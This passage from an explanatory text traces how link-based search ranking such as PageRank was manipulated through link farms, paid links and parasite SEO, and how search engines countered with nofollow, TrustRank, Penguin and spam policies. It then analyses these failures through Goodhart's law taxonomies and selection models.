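A link farm is a form of Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities, in this case pages, to influence a reputation system. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that every symmetric ranking method, including PageRank, is vulnerable to this attack. A symmetric method uses only the pattern of links and gives no page special treatment.

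For the proof, suppose that the owner of an obscure page builds a complete copy of the web, with a false page in place of every real one. The copy of the Yahoo! home page has as many links as the original, from copies of the same pages. A method that uses only the pattern of links can't tell the two apart, so it must give them the same score. The owner now has a page that ties with Yahoo! for the top score.

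The theorem alone doesn't show that an attack is practical, because nobody could copy the whole web. An attack on PageRank takes far less than that. According to the table, the owner of a page that nobody links to can raise its score from 0.15 to 1.00 with one false page. In the artificial web that Baeza-Yates and colleagues used for testing, the lower half of the pages had 10% of the total score, or 0.2 each on average, so one false page would probably lift the owner's page above most of them.

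A ranking method can avoid the theorem's conclusion by treating some pages as more trustworthy from the start. The variant in which the bored surfer always returns to a chosen page does this, and so does TrustRank, a later method that starts from pages checked by hand. But somebody has to choose the pages, and the choice changes everyone's ranking. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a game between rankers and spammers. It evaluates a method by both its resistance to spam and the distortion its protective measures cause.

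### Links for sale

Owners of well-linked pages soon found that they could sell links. In August 2002 Search King, a company in Oklahoma City run by Bob Massa, launched the PR Ad Network. The network charged clients for text links on sites with a high PageRank and shared the fee with the sites' owners. The PageRank that Google's toolbar showed for Search King's home page then fell from 8 to 4, and the network's own page lost its score.

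Search King sued Google in October 2002, claiming that Google had lowered the scores on purpose and damaged its business. Google replied that a PageRank was an opinion protected by the First Amendment. A federal court in Oklahoma agreed and dismissed the case in May 2003. It reasoned that the result was not objective even though the calculation was, because nobody could prove that Google had rated a page's relative importance wrongly. Page and his colleagues had described PageRank in 1998 as a method for rating pages "objectively and mechanically". The ruling left Google free to mark down sites that sold links.

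The trade in PageRank continued. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) passes on a report that people who sold PageRank on eBay had seen their scores drop. It also describes how a seller could fake a high score by redirecting a page to a site such as google.com, which made the toolbar show that site's score for the seller's page. Buyers who relied on the toolbar could pay for a score that the page didn't have.

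In the most public case, the large retailer J.C. Penney ranked first or close to it in Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other products over the 2010 holiday season. It ranked above Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The *New York Times* asked Doug Pierce, a search consultant, to find out why. He found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's site with anchor text such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress". Many were on sites unrelated to clothes, and some were on sites that seemed almost abandoned.

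The newspaper published the story in February 2011, after telling Google what it had found. Google lowered Penney's pages in its search results, and the one for Samsonite luggage fell from first place to 71st in about two hours. Penney denied authorizing the links and dismissed the firm that handled its search rankings.

Penney sold dresses, so someone who clicked on the first result could probably buy one. The false links therefore harmed searchers less than a link farm for a fake pharmacy would have. The main losers were other shops, which may have had better dresses but had not bought links. Nobody outside Google would have known about the links if a newspaper had not gone looking for them.

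### Did links become a commodity?

*On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) argues that link ranking itself created this market. Once links determined which sites were seen, website owners had to ask for them or buy them, and links became goods for trade. The paper also argues that getting links took time that owners could have spent on useful content. Commercial sites gained an advantage because they could turn visitors into money and spend it on more links, while an academic with an excellent page had no such income.

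There is good evidence that links were traded. By 2006, sellers and brokers offered them at prices that depended on a published score, and there were counterfeit links. Deepak P and colleagues describe a less obvious form of payment, in which businesses offer customers a discount for writing a review.

The claim that an owner can't create links from important pages, and must get them from the owners of those pages, somewhat overstates how much owners depended on other people. Comment spammers created such links themselves, and link farms turned unimportant pages into important ones. Much of the manipulation therefore took place without anyone buying or selling links.

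The claim about content is harder to assess, because Deepak P and colleagues offer no measurements of how owners spent their time. The right comparison is with a web whose search engines ranked pages some other way. Before Google, owners put their effort into keyword stuffing, which made pages worse to read. Buying links at least left the page unchanged. Link ranking also gave some owners a reason to produce content, because a good page could attract links for free, and even a honey pot had to contain something useful. In the fan-site study, the sites with the most links were mostly ones that experts considered good, but their owners had little to gain from traffic, so the study doesn't show what happened in commercial subjects.

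The commercial advantage is plausible, and the Penney case fits it. The company study by Upstill and colleagues found that big firms and famous brands had higher PageRanks, but fame would produce that result even if nobody bought links. A proper test would compare commercial and non-commercial pages of similar quality before and after people began to buy links. Deepak P and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

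### When manipulation pays

All these techniques depend on a simple condition. Manipulation pays when a false link costs less than the traffic it brings is worth. For a whole set of links, and allowing for the risk that the search engine notices, this becomes:

extra visits × profit per visit > number of links × cost per link + chance of a penalty × loss from the penalty

The *Times* estimated that a first-place ranking for "dresses" brought J.C. Penney about 3.8 million visits a month. If each visit was worth only one cent to the company, the ranking was worth $38,000 a month. If the company would have had none of these visits without the 2,015 links, the links were profitable at any price below about $19 each per month. At ten cents a visit, the limit would be about $190.

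Page and his colleagues had expected the price of links to limit buying. But adding a link to an existing page costs its owner almost nothing, so competing sellers can charge very little. The price stays up mainly because sellers risk a penalty. Owners of nearly abandoned sites have little to lose, which may be why so many of Penney's links were on such sites.

The other techniques were even cheaper. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that an extra page on a server costs extremely little. Spammers had to pay for domain names and internet addresses, but could spread the cost over many pages. Free weblog hosting removed even that expense. Comment spam mainly required writing a program, after which each additional link cost almost nothing.

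The value of a visit varied much more from site to site than the cost of a link did. A fan site earned nothing from extra visitors, while an online pharmacy or casino could make money from each one. Amit Singhal of Google estimated that spammers could have earned $4.5 billion in 2004 if they had completely fooled every search engine on every commercially useful query. They never came close to that, but a small part of the sum would pay for a great many links.

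Google bombers fit the condition less well, because they earned nothing from the traffic. They made the links for amusement or politics, and 32 links took a few minutes each.

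## How search engines tried to repair the measure

A search engine can make manipulation less profitable by giving suspect links less weight or by penalizing the sites they point to, and Google has tried both. Each repair replaced the rule "count every link" with a more selective one, and people then adapted to the new rule.

### Nofollow

In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search agreed to support nofollow, an attribute (rel="nofollow") in the code of a link. The link looks and works the same for readers, but the companies promised that their search engines would give the destination no credit for it. The main makers of weblog software soon made their programs add the attribute to every link in a comment.

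The repair was based on the assumption that links left by visitors were poor evidence of quality, so losing the honest ones would not matter much. The repair should have protected the rankings from spam comments on any weblog that used the mark.

The mark did less for webloggers. A spammer's program could post to a marked weblog as easily as to an unmarked one, so spammers had no reason to check for the mark. If nine weblogs in ten used it, a spammer could make up the loss by posting ten times as many comments, with almost no extra effort. Comment spam continued, and webloggers kept relying on filters such as Akismet, which came out later that year.

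Honest links lost weight along with the spam. A commenter's link to a better source got the same mark as a spammer's link to an online pharmacy. The biggest loss probably came in January 2007, when the English-language Wikipedia began to mark all its links to other sites. Spammers had been adding links to articles, but volunteers had checked many of the others, and those were some of the best evidence on the web that somebody had read a page and found it useful.

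Besides fighting spam, site owners used nofollow to direct more of a page's score to the links they chose. On a page with ten links, marking five of them, such as those to the login page and the terms of use, doubled the share of the score that each of the others passed on. In 2009 Matt Cutts revealed that Google had stopped this from working more than a year earlier. Google now divided the score by ten whether or not some links were marked, and the marked links' share was passed to no page.

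In September 2019 Google said it would treat nofollow as a hint, which it could ignore. It also introduced two more specific marks, "sponsored" for paid links and "ugc" for links in user-generated content. Google said that marked links contained useful information, such as anchor text, and that looking at all links helped it recognize unnatural patterns. By then several large news sites were marking every outbound link as a precaution, so the mark was often not a judgment of the particular link. After the change, Google could again decide whether to count a marked link, but outsiders can't tell which ones it now counts.

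### TrustRank

Nofollow depended on site owners to label their links. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a method that needs experts to label only a small number of sites. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" uses an imaginary web of four good pages and three spam pages to show how trust can spread through links. An expert checks three of the seven pages and finds that two are good. If the method trusts every page within two links of those two, it finds all the good pages and no spam. If it goes one link further, it also trusts a spam page, because one of the good pages links to it. Trust should therefore shrink with distance from the pages the expert found to be good.

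TrustRank achieves this by changing one term of the PageRank formula. It divides the base score among the approved pages, which it calls seeds, and gives the rest nothing. With T(p) for the trust of page p and L(q) for the number of links on page q:

T(p) = 0.15 × d(p) + 0.85 × (the sum of T(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p)

Here d(p) is the same for every seed and zero for every other page. A seed with ten links passes 8.5% of its trust through each link. If a page it links to also has ten links, each of those passes on 0.7% of the seed's trust.

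Link farms lose most of their power under this formula, because their pages start with no trust. The earlier formula for the score of a farm's target, (0.15 + x + 0.1275k) / 0.2775, becomes:

t = x / 0.2775

The number of boosting pages, k, no longer affects the result, but the farm still multiplies x, the trust it receives from outside, by 3.6. A spammer therefore needs a link from a trusted site, obtained through a comment, a payment or a honey pot.

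Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from AltaVista's index, using fewer than 200 seeds. They sorted the sites by score into 20 groups, highest first, and checked a sample from each group by hand. Under PageRank, almost a fifth of the sites in the second group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. The result is strong for so little manual work, but the spammers in the sample had built their farms to beat PageRank and had not yet had a chance to adapt to TrustRank.

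The choice of seeds favours established sites, because the researchers picked sites controlled by an identifiable organization, such as a university, a government body or a company. An excellent page by an unknown author gets no trust until a chain of links reaches it from a seed. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up from 2006, points out that the method also favours subjects with large communities of sites. Calculating trust separately for each topic, as the paper proposes, left up to 43% less spam among the top-ranked sites than ordinary TrustRank did.

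### Penguin and the problem with punishment

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, a change to its algorithm that lowered the rankings of sites it judged to be breaking its spam rules, especially by taking part in link schemes. Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3.1% of English-language searches. Unlike the action against J.C. Penney, Penguin didn't depend on a tip-off.

Penguin's weakness was that a site's owner doesn't control who links to it. Suppose a set of paid links costs $1,000 and, if Google doesn't detect it, brings in $10,000 of profit before that cost. If Google merely ignores the links it detects, buying them pays whenever the chance of detection is below 90%. If detection also brings a penalty that costs the site $20,000, buying them pays only when the chance is below 30%. The penalty is a much better deterrent, but it also lets a competitor harm the site by spending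 the same $1,000 on links to it. With a 90% chance of detection, the expected damage is $18,000, and it rises as detection improves.

People in search engine optimization (SEO), the trade of raising pages in search results, called this negative SEO. It's hard to know how often it worked, because site owners penalized for links they had bought had reason to blame a rival. Google had once assured owners on its help pages that competitors could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. In 2012 it softened this to say that it worked hard to prevent such harm.

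That October Google released a tool that let site owners disavow links by listing the ones they wanted Google to ignore. This gave victims a remedy, but they had to find the bad links themselves. Relief could also take a long time, because Google updated Penguin only occasionally. Nearly two years passed between the updates of October 2014 and September 2016.

The 2016 version ran continuously, and Google said it now devalued spam links instead of demoting the whole site. In December 2022 Google extended this approach with SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that looked for sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on. Google called this "neutralizing" the links. It kept manual penalties for blatant cases.

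Ignoring bad links removes most of the reason for negative SEO and is a better way to treat innocent links such as blogrolls. But a buyer whom Google catches loses only the price of the links, so it makes sense to keep buying as long as links are cheap and some get through.

### How much links count now

Much of the best evidence about Google's current ranking comes from the antitrust case that the US government brought against it in 2020. An internal presentation from 2017 described three pillars of ranking: the text of the page, the anchor text of links to it, and what users do with the results. Notes of a February 2025 interview with Hyung-Jin Kim, a senior search engineer at Google, describe PageRank as a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source" and one input to a page's quality score. Anchor text counts separately, as evidence of whether the page fits the query.

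On this account, the present PageRank resembles TrustRank more than the formula of 1998. Internal Google documentation that leaked in May 2024 supports this. Its roughly 2,500 pages describe more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store. They list several versions of PageRank and recommend one that uses a "nearest seeds" method. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from material that was out of context, outdated or incomplete. The warning was fair, since the documents don't give the weight of any attribute, and Google may not use all of the attributes. But the documents and Kim's interview are separate sources, and both describe a PageRank that uses seeds.

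Google's employees have publicly played down links. Gary Illyes, a Google analyst, said in 2023 that links had not been among the top three ranking signals for some time, and in 2024 that Google needed very few links to rank a page. Google's own guide to its ranking systems still listed PageRank as a core system in 2025. These statements can all be true, because a signal can help to rank pages without being one of the three most important. Google also has an interest in persuading people that links matter little, since they would then buy fewer links.

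Outsiders can only check this roughly. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) compared PageRank, calculated from a public crawl, with estimates of the search traffic that news sites received, and found a correlation of 0.79 on logarithmic scales. This doesn't show that PageRank causes the traffic, because a famous newspaper would attract both links and searchers under almost any ranking.

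### Borrowed reputation

If trust spreads outward from established sites, the best place to put a commercial page is on one of them. A newspaper may have earned millions of honest links with its journalism, and a page of discount codes on the same site can benefit from them without any fake links. The SEO trade calls this parasite SEO. According to Fortune (2024), one motive is that affiliate links, which pay a site a commission when a reader clicks on them and buys something, can be very lucrative on a page that ranks high.

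In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse", which it widened that November. The policy bars third parties from publishing pages on a site in order to exploit its ranking. Freelance articles and partner content can be legitimate, as Kurir's *Google menja pravila u Evropi* explains, but they violate the policy when someone publishes them mainly to use the host's reputation. The policy therefore depends on motive, like the rough test for an honest link. One can ask whether the page would be on the site if search engines ignored the site's reputation. An advertiser might well sponsor a newspaper article anyway, to reach the paper's readers, but a company that sells discount codes would have less reason to rent a section of the newspaper's site.

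Google's staff enforced the policy with manual actions, penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Publishers complained that these penalized ordinary business practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, lists sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships as normal sources of income for a news organization, and notes that a manual action could remove such an organization from search almost overnight.

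On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content". Google could have been fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google replied that the investigation risked making search results worse, RTÉ reported.

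According to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), Google changed its site reputation policy to avoid a fine, and on August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy stopped affecting results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The European Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applied the new policy. The old policy still applies elsewhere, so a page can now rank in the EEA but disappear from results in other regions (Rijo, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, 2026).

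Google still treats these pages differently in Europe. Montti (2026), in *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*, reports that the company is replacing the penalties with a system that can rank the affected sections of a site independently. A section on discount codes would then have to rank on its own merits. Google made the same change with Penguin in 2016, when it moved from punishing a site to changing what counted in its favour. This approach is probably better, because it removes the borrowed advantage without requiring Google to judge the publisher's motives. But publishers may notice little difference if a sponsored section ranks as badly without the newspaper's reputation as it would with a penalty.

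### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

The most detailed study of whether these repairs made the results better is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They looked at product reviews, where commissions give publishers a strong reason to optimize. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They ran the searches in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period that included eleven major changes to Google's ranking.

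For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on 200 million popular pages using ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages only by their words. They also classified the most common sites in each engine's results by hand, distinguishing review farms, which produced large numbers of low-effort reviews, from spam sites, which had no real editorial content.

| | Result pages with affiliate links | Common sites that were review farms | Common sites that were spam |
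|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |

ChatNoir, which ranks pages by matching words, a method PageRank had once easily beaten, returned the least spam, probably in part because nobody tries to rank high in it. But only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% for Startpage, and half of its most common sites were shops, so it was not a better search engine.

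In the Startpage and Bing results, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was more repetitive. The correlation between a position in the results and the average number of affiliate links there was −0.99. That figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because averaging over so many pages removes nearly all the variation between them. Bevendorff and colleagues stress that it can't predict where any one page will rank. An affiliate link also doesn't make a review bad, since some sites that earn commissions publish honest tests.

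Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's updates pushed spam sites out, often within two weeks, but affiliate pages slowly returned between updates. Over the whole year, affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat. Bing started out worse but improved more. On the pages in its results with the most affiliate links, the number of those links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. In all the engines, however, the vocabulary of the pages became steadily more repetitive, which the researchers take as a sign that the content was not improving.

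They could not tell whether links had helped the spam sites rank. Some of the sites, such as socialmoms.com, looked like established domains that somebody had sold or hijacked, and such a domain may already have years of genuine links. The newcomers among Google's 30 most common sites were most often magazines. This suggests that a low-quality review section on a respected site was profitable about a year before Google acted against the practice.

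The study covered one year and one kind of query, so it can't show whether Google is worse than it was in 2003 or 2012. In April 2024, after the study period, Google said its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It did not publish the data or explain how it had measured quality, so nobody else can check the figure.

### Removing links to unreliable news sites

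A search engine might also use links to reduce the spread of false news. Carragher and colleagues tested this on 3,211 news sites that earlier projects had labelled for reliability, mostly using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They held that an intervention should not penalize a site directly for its inbound links, because its owner can't control them. So they looked for link schemes, which they defined as sites that sent huge numbers of links to unreliable news, and removed those sites' links for everyone.

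In their first experiment, they removed the links of 250 such schemes and used a statistical model to predict each news site's search traffic. The model predicted a 35% fall for unreliable sites and 11% for reliable ones. They also tried giving less weight to links that one site repeated on many pages, as a blogroll does, and more weight to the rest. With both changes, the predicted falls were 32% and 5%. These numbers probably overstate the effect, because the model learned from existing sites that more links go with more traffic, and popular sites would have more of both anyway.

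In their second experiment, which did not need a model of traffic, they calculated PageRank on a public map of 93.9 million sites and 1.6 billion links, before and after removing the schemes' links. To find more schemes, they used Anti-TrustRank, a reversed form of TrustRank that starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards to the sites that link to them. Unreliable news sites lost 10% of their PageRank on average, and reliable ones lost 2%.

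The side effects were considerable. About 2.8 million sites lost more than 10% of their PageRank. Of the roughly 3,200 hardest-hit sites whose subject was known, 172 dealt with law and government and 89 were universities or colleges, compared with 14 gambling sites. Carragher and colleagues suggest that link schemes link to respectable sites as camouflage. Another possible reason is that the ten sites with the highest Anti-TrustRank scores included Wikipedia and two large weblog hosts, Blogspot and WordPress. Removing every link from those three would destroy a great deal of honest evidence. (Wikipedia's links normally have the nofollow mark, but the public map doesn't record it.)

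A stricter definition was more accurate. When the researchers looked for sites closely connected to both unreliable news and scam casinos, 65 of the 70 with the highest scores were link schemes. But removing the links of schemes found this way reduced PageRank by only 5% for unreliable news sites and 1% for reliable ones.

They also tried the opposite approach, using reliable news sites as seeds in the manner of TrustRank. This multiplied the PageRank of those sites by an average of 646, and even that of unreliable news sites by almost five. The choice of seeds can outweigh everything else in the ranking, so a search engine that relied heavily on them would in effect be choosing which sites rank highest.

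### Secrecy, more signals and clicks

Search engines have also kept their ranking methods secret, as Henzinger advised in 2001, so spammers have to experiment. But anyone can see the results of an experiment in the rankings, and secrets leak, as those of the Russian search engine Yandex did in 2023 and Google's did in 2024. Secrecy also prevents honest owners from finding out why their pages fell. It prevents researchers from testing repairs on a real search engine, which Carragher and colleagues call arguably the biggest limitation of their work.

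Competition law is now making secrecy harder. In September 2025 a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google appealed, and in January 2026 its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, argued that fighting spam depended on obscurity. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to start sharing search data with other search engines from January 2027, as Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* reports. The European order covers anonymized data about searches, so Google won't have to publish a formula that spammers could copy, but rivals may be able to learn from the data which results users prefer.

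Combining many signals is a stronger defence. If links make up a fifth of a page's score, even a perfect link farm can fake only that fifth. This helps less when one person can fake several signals. A publisher of product reviews can write long pages, add headings, repeat popular phrases and buy an old domain in the same week. For an unusual query such as "best anvils", where few good pages compete, one or two faked signals may be enough to rank highly.

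Clicks are harder to fake in bulk than links, because fake clicks have to look like the behaviour of many different people. Testimony in the antitrust case showed that a Google system called Navboost uses 13 months of clicks to adjust rankings. Clicks also let people without a website influence rankings, which addresses one of the complaints about weblogs in 2003. If most people who search for "Demosthenes" click on pages about the orator, a weblogger's blogroll won't keep another page at the top of the results.

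But a small crowd can coordinate clicks as easily as links. In 2014 Rand Fishkin, an SEO consultant, asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on his weblog. About 200 people did so, and within hours his page rose from seventh place to first. The phrase was obscure, like most targets of Google bombs, and the effect would probably be much weaker for a popular search.

Clicks are also a poor measure of quality even when nobody is manipulating them. A page that already ranks high collects more clicks, just as it collects more links. A click shows only that a result looked promising, or at most that the visitor stayed for a while. If someone reads a confident but worthless review to the end and buys the wrong headphones, the visit still counts in the review's favor.

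## Why a proxy fails when it is used to select

Links, clicks and repeated keywords all became worse guides to quality once search engines ranked pages by them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen to any proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, a regulator who can't observe the goal sets a threshold on the metric and keeps only what scores above it. A search engine does much the same when it picks its top ten results.

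### Noise in the link count

The regressional type needs nothing but noise. Suppose a page's link score is its quality plus a random error. A page with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error, so its quality tends to be less impressive than its score. If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), and we measure everything from the average, then:

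expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variances of quality and error are both 1, a page 3 units above average in links has an expected quality of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If people also make links for reasons unrelated to quality, and this adds 2 to the variance of the error, the expected quality of a page with the same score falls to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

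This somewhat exaggerates the harm to searchers, because a search engine picks pages by their rank, and manipulation spreads the scores out, making a score of 3 less exceptional. The page that beats 99% of the others has a score of 3.3 before the manipulation and 4.7 after it. Its expected quality falls from 1.64 to 1.16, a loss of 29% rather than half.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional type isn't really Goodhart's law. Height helps in basketball, but the best player may be only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. The relation was imperfect from the start, but it hasn't collapsed, because taller people are still better on average. The objection seems right about the 1.5, since the page with the most links is still the best bet. The drop to 0.75 is different because the relation itself got weaker.

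*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional type is the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a noisy score. But a uniform discount doesn't change a ranking, since halving every score leaves the pages in the same order. Discounting helps only if the search engine discounts some links more than others (for example, links to casinos more than links to beekeeping pages) or combines links with other evidence.

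The calculation also assumes that manipulation helps good and bad pages equally. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on quality. If the two have covariance c, the fraction in the formula becomes:

(variance of quality + c) / (variance of quality + variance of error + 2c)

Selecting for a high score still raises expected quality if quality varies more than the error does. In the example with manipulation, the error varies three times as much as quality. If c, the covariance of quality and error, is −0.5 because owners of poor pages make more of the false links, the expected quality of a page with a score of 3 drops from 0.75 to 0.5. If c is −1, it drops to zero, and the number of links doesn't predict quality. If c is below −1, pages with more links are worse on average.

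### Extreme scores, feedback and opponents

Extremal failure happens when very high scores arise under conditions unlike those in which people first observed the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant cite an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The fan-site study ranked at most 258 sites at a time, while a search engine covers billions of pages. In a normal distribution, the best of 100 pages is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10 billion is more than 6. At that extreme, links may reflect something other than quality. The download page for a free program, for instance, could collect a link from every site whose files need that program, however bad the page is.

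The correspondence is loose, because most queries have far fewer than 10 billion matches. The pornographic pages in the top 20 by plain PageRank also had extreme scores, but an opponent probably produced those scores.

In causal failure, the regulator's own action changes the relation between the proxy and the goal. Building many windmills in a windy place, for example, can slow the wind. Similarly, Google's ranking brought the top pages more links, so links came to reflect past rankings. The windmill example fits Google's case better than the formal definition does, because the definition describes a regulator who intervenes to raise the metric, and Google wasn't trying to raise anybody's link count.

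*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the causal type as a more general form of the regressional one. A feature may correlate with quality only because both have a common cause, so selecting for the feature does not improve quality. The number of pages on a fan site probably correlated with quality because both reflected the owner's effort, but an owner who splits one page into ten has done no more work on the content.

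Adversarial failure happens when other people, with different goals, manipulate the proxy. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Inbound links similarly brought visitors from Google, so people built link farms to produce links.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version, in which the agent looks for cases where the metric is already too high. For example, someone might buy an abandoned domain because it has more old links than the new content will deserve. The search engine then ranks that content too high, even though the buyer has made no false links.

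*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* finds the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that failures involving several parties are the same as single-party failures, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. Inbound links fit this account, since paid links add noise and link farms produce extreme scores. "Adversarial" therefore describes who causes a failure, while the other three categories describe how it happens, so one case can belong to two types.

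### Where mutual linking fits

Links among weblogs don't fit any of the four types neatly. Webloggers were not opponents of Google. Manheim and Garrabrant also define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes, but most of these links would have existed without Google.

The closest match is a minor case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", in which the metric depends on both the goal and something else. For inbound links, the other cause is membership in a group that links a lot. Manheim and Garrabrant treat such a cause as extra noise if it behaves like the error the regulator expected, and as a form of extremal failure if it doesn't.

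An error that voters share affects many votes at once, so it doesn't average out like ordinary noise. If ten people judge a page independently, the variance of their average error is a tenth of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they read the same weblogs and know the same people, the variance is 55% of one person's, and adding more voters can't bring it below half.

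Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that agents can "stumble into" such failures as well as exploit them on purpose, a description that fits the webloggers of 2003.

### Heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In the earlier example, quality and error each have a variance of 1. Suppose that one page in 1,000 also gets an extra 10 units for reasons unrelated to quality, perhaps a joke or a link farm.

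| Link score | Chance that the page had a windfall | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 96% | −1.3 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | −1.0 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

Up to a point, more links mean a better page. But a page with a score of 7 almost certainly had a windfall that added 10 points. Without it, the score would have been −3, so the page is probably poor.

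El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They select the share of items that score highest on the measure and work out what happens to the goal as that share shrinks, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps improving. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, the goal eventually stops improving. If the error follows a power law, the goal first improves and then gets worse, until the selected items are no better than random ones.

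For errors with heavy tails, they offer a rough rule. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The minimum share is nearly half of all items with a correlation of 0.9, and 14% with 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A search engine that shows ten of 10,000 matching pages keeps only 0.1%, and no study has found a correlation between links and quality close to what the rule would require.

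Whether the rule applies to links is uncertain. Link counts are certainly very lopsided, but the theorems are about the error, and measuring that would take quality ratings for a large sample of pages that includes the most heavily linked ones. If quality has a ceiling, like the experts' scale of 1 to 7, a heavy tail in the link counts must come from the error. If quality means a page's total value to its readers, a few pages may be worth thousands of times as much as most, and the tail could reflect that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works extremely well at the top. (Their power-law results also need exponents above 3, so they don't cover the very heaviest tails.)

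The effect of selecting by links also depends on how quality and luck combine. Suppose each extra unit of quality doubles a page's links, and luck multiplies them too. The link counts can then have a heavy tail while their logarithms follow a normal distribution. In that case the page with the most links is still the best choice, so lopsided link counts alone don't show that selection does harm.

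Stricter selection seems to have helped among the fan sites, where the top five included a larger share of good sites than the top ten did. But the pornographic pages that plain PageRank ranked near the top suggest that selecting only the very highest-ranked pages can make the results worse.

Lighter tails aren't always safer, either. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly in items of little value, as they would if owners of worthless pages bought most of the links. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal falls toward zero, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter.

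### How a ranking changes the web it ranks

Quality causes links, at least in part, but a search engine has to infer quality from links. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a well-linked page is good depends on how common good pages are. Suppose that 20% of pages are good, and that 60% of good pages and 10% of bad ones are well linked. Then 60% of the well-linked pages are good.

But visitors are worth money, so a successful search engine attracts people who produce cheap pages in bulk. If good pages fall to 5% of the web, only 24% of the well-linked pages are good, even though each kind of page is as likely to be well linked as before. If owners of bad pages then make enough links that 40% of their pages are well linked, the figure drops to 7%. A search engine that corrected only for false links would miss the effect of the fall in the share of good pages.

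Optimization by proxy is one name for this pattern, in which using a proxy leads people to produce the proxy without the quality it stands for.

The web can change in this way even if no site owner decides to manipulate anything. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) models a system in which low-scoring competitors risk dropping out, and newcomers that copy the winners' practices replace those that do. On the web, sites that happened to trade links would get more visitors and survive longer, and newcomers would imitate them. In the model, corruption of the measure levels off at a point that depends on how much information the proxy contains and how much people care about doing the job well.

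Manipulators can also spend more effort on each page than a search engine can. A single machine that spent one second on each of 10 billion pages would need over 300 years, while the owner of one page can work on it all day. This advantage is limited, because a search engine can concentrate on the few pages near the top of its results, and one good detection method can catch thousands of link farms at once. Writing a program that recognizes a good page is a bigger obstacle than computing time, and would still be necessary if that time were unlimited.

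Quality is never directly visible, so a search engine cannot replace proxies with a direct measure of it. Even a human expert infers a page's quality from what it says, how it is written and who wrote it. A search engine can only collect more and better evidence. This is a strong objection to treating proxies as a mistake that a cleverer engineer would avoid. Some proxies are still better than others, because they are much harder to fake.

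In the extreme case, faking the evidence might require making a good page, and it's unclear what harm that would do. Most manipulators stop well short of that. A page with ads may earn the most if it is useful enough to rank but leaves visitors unsatisfied, so that they click on an ad.

### Raising the threshold

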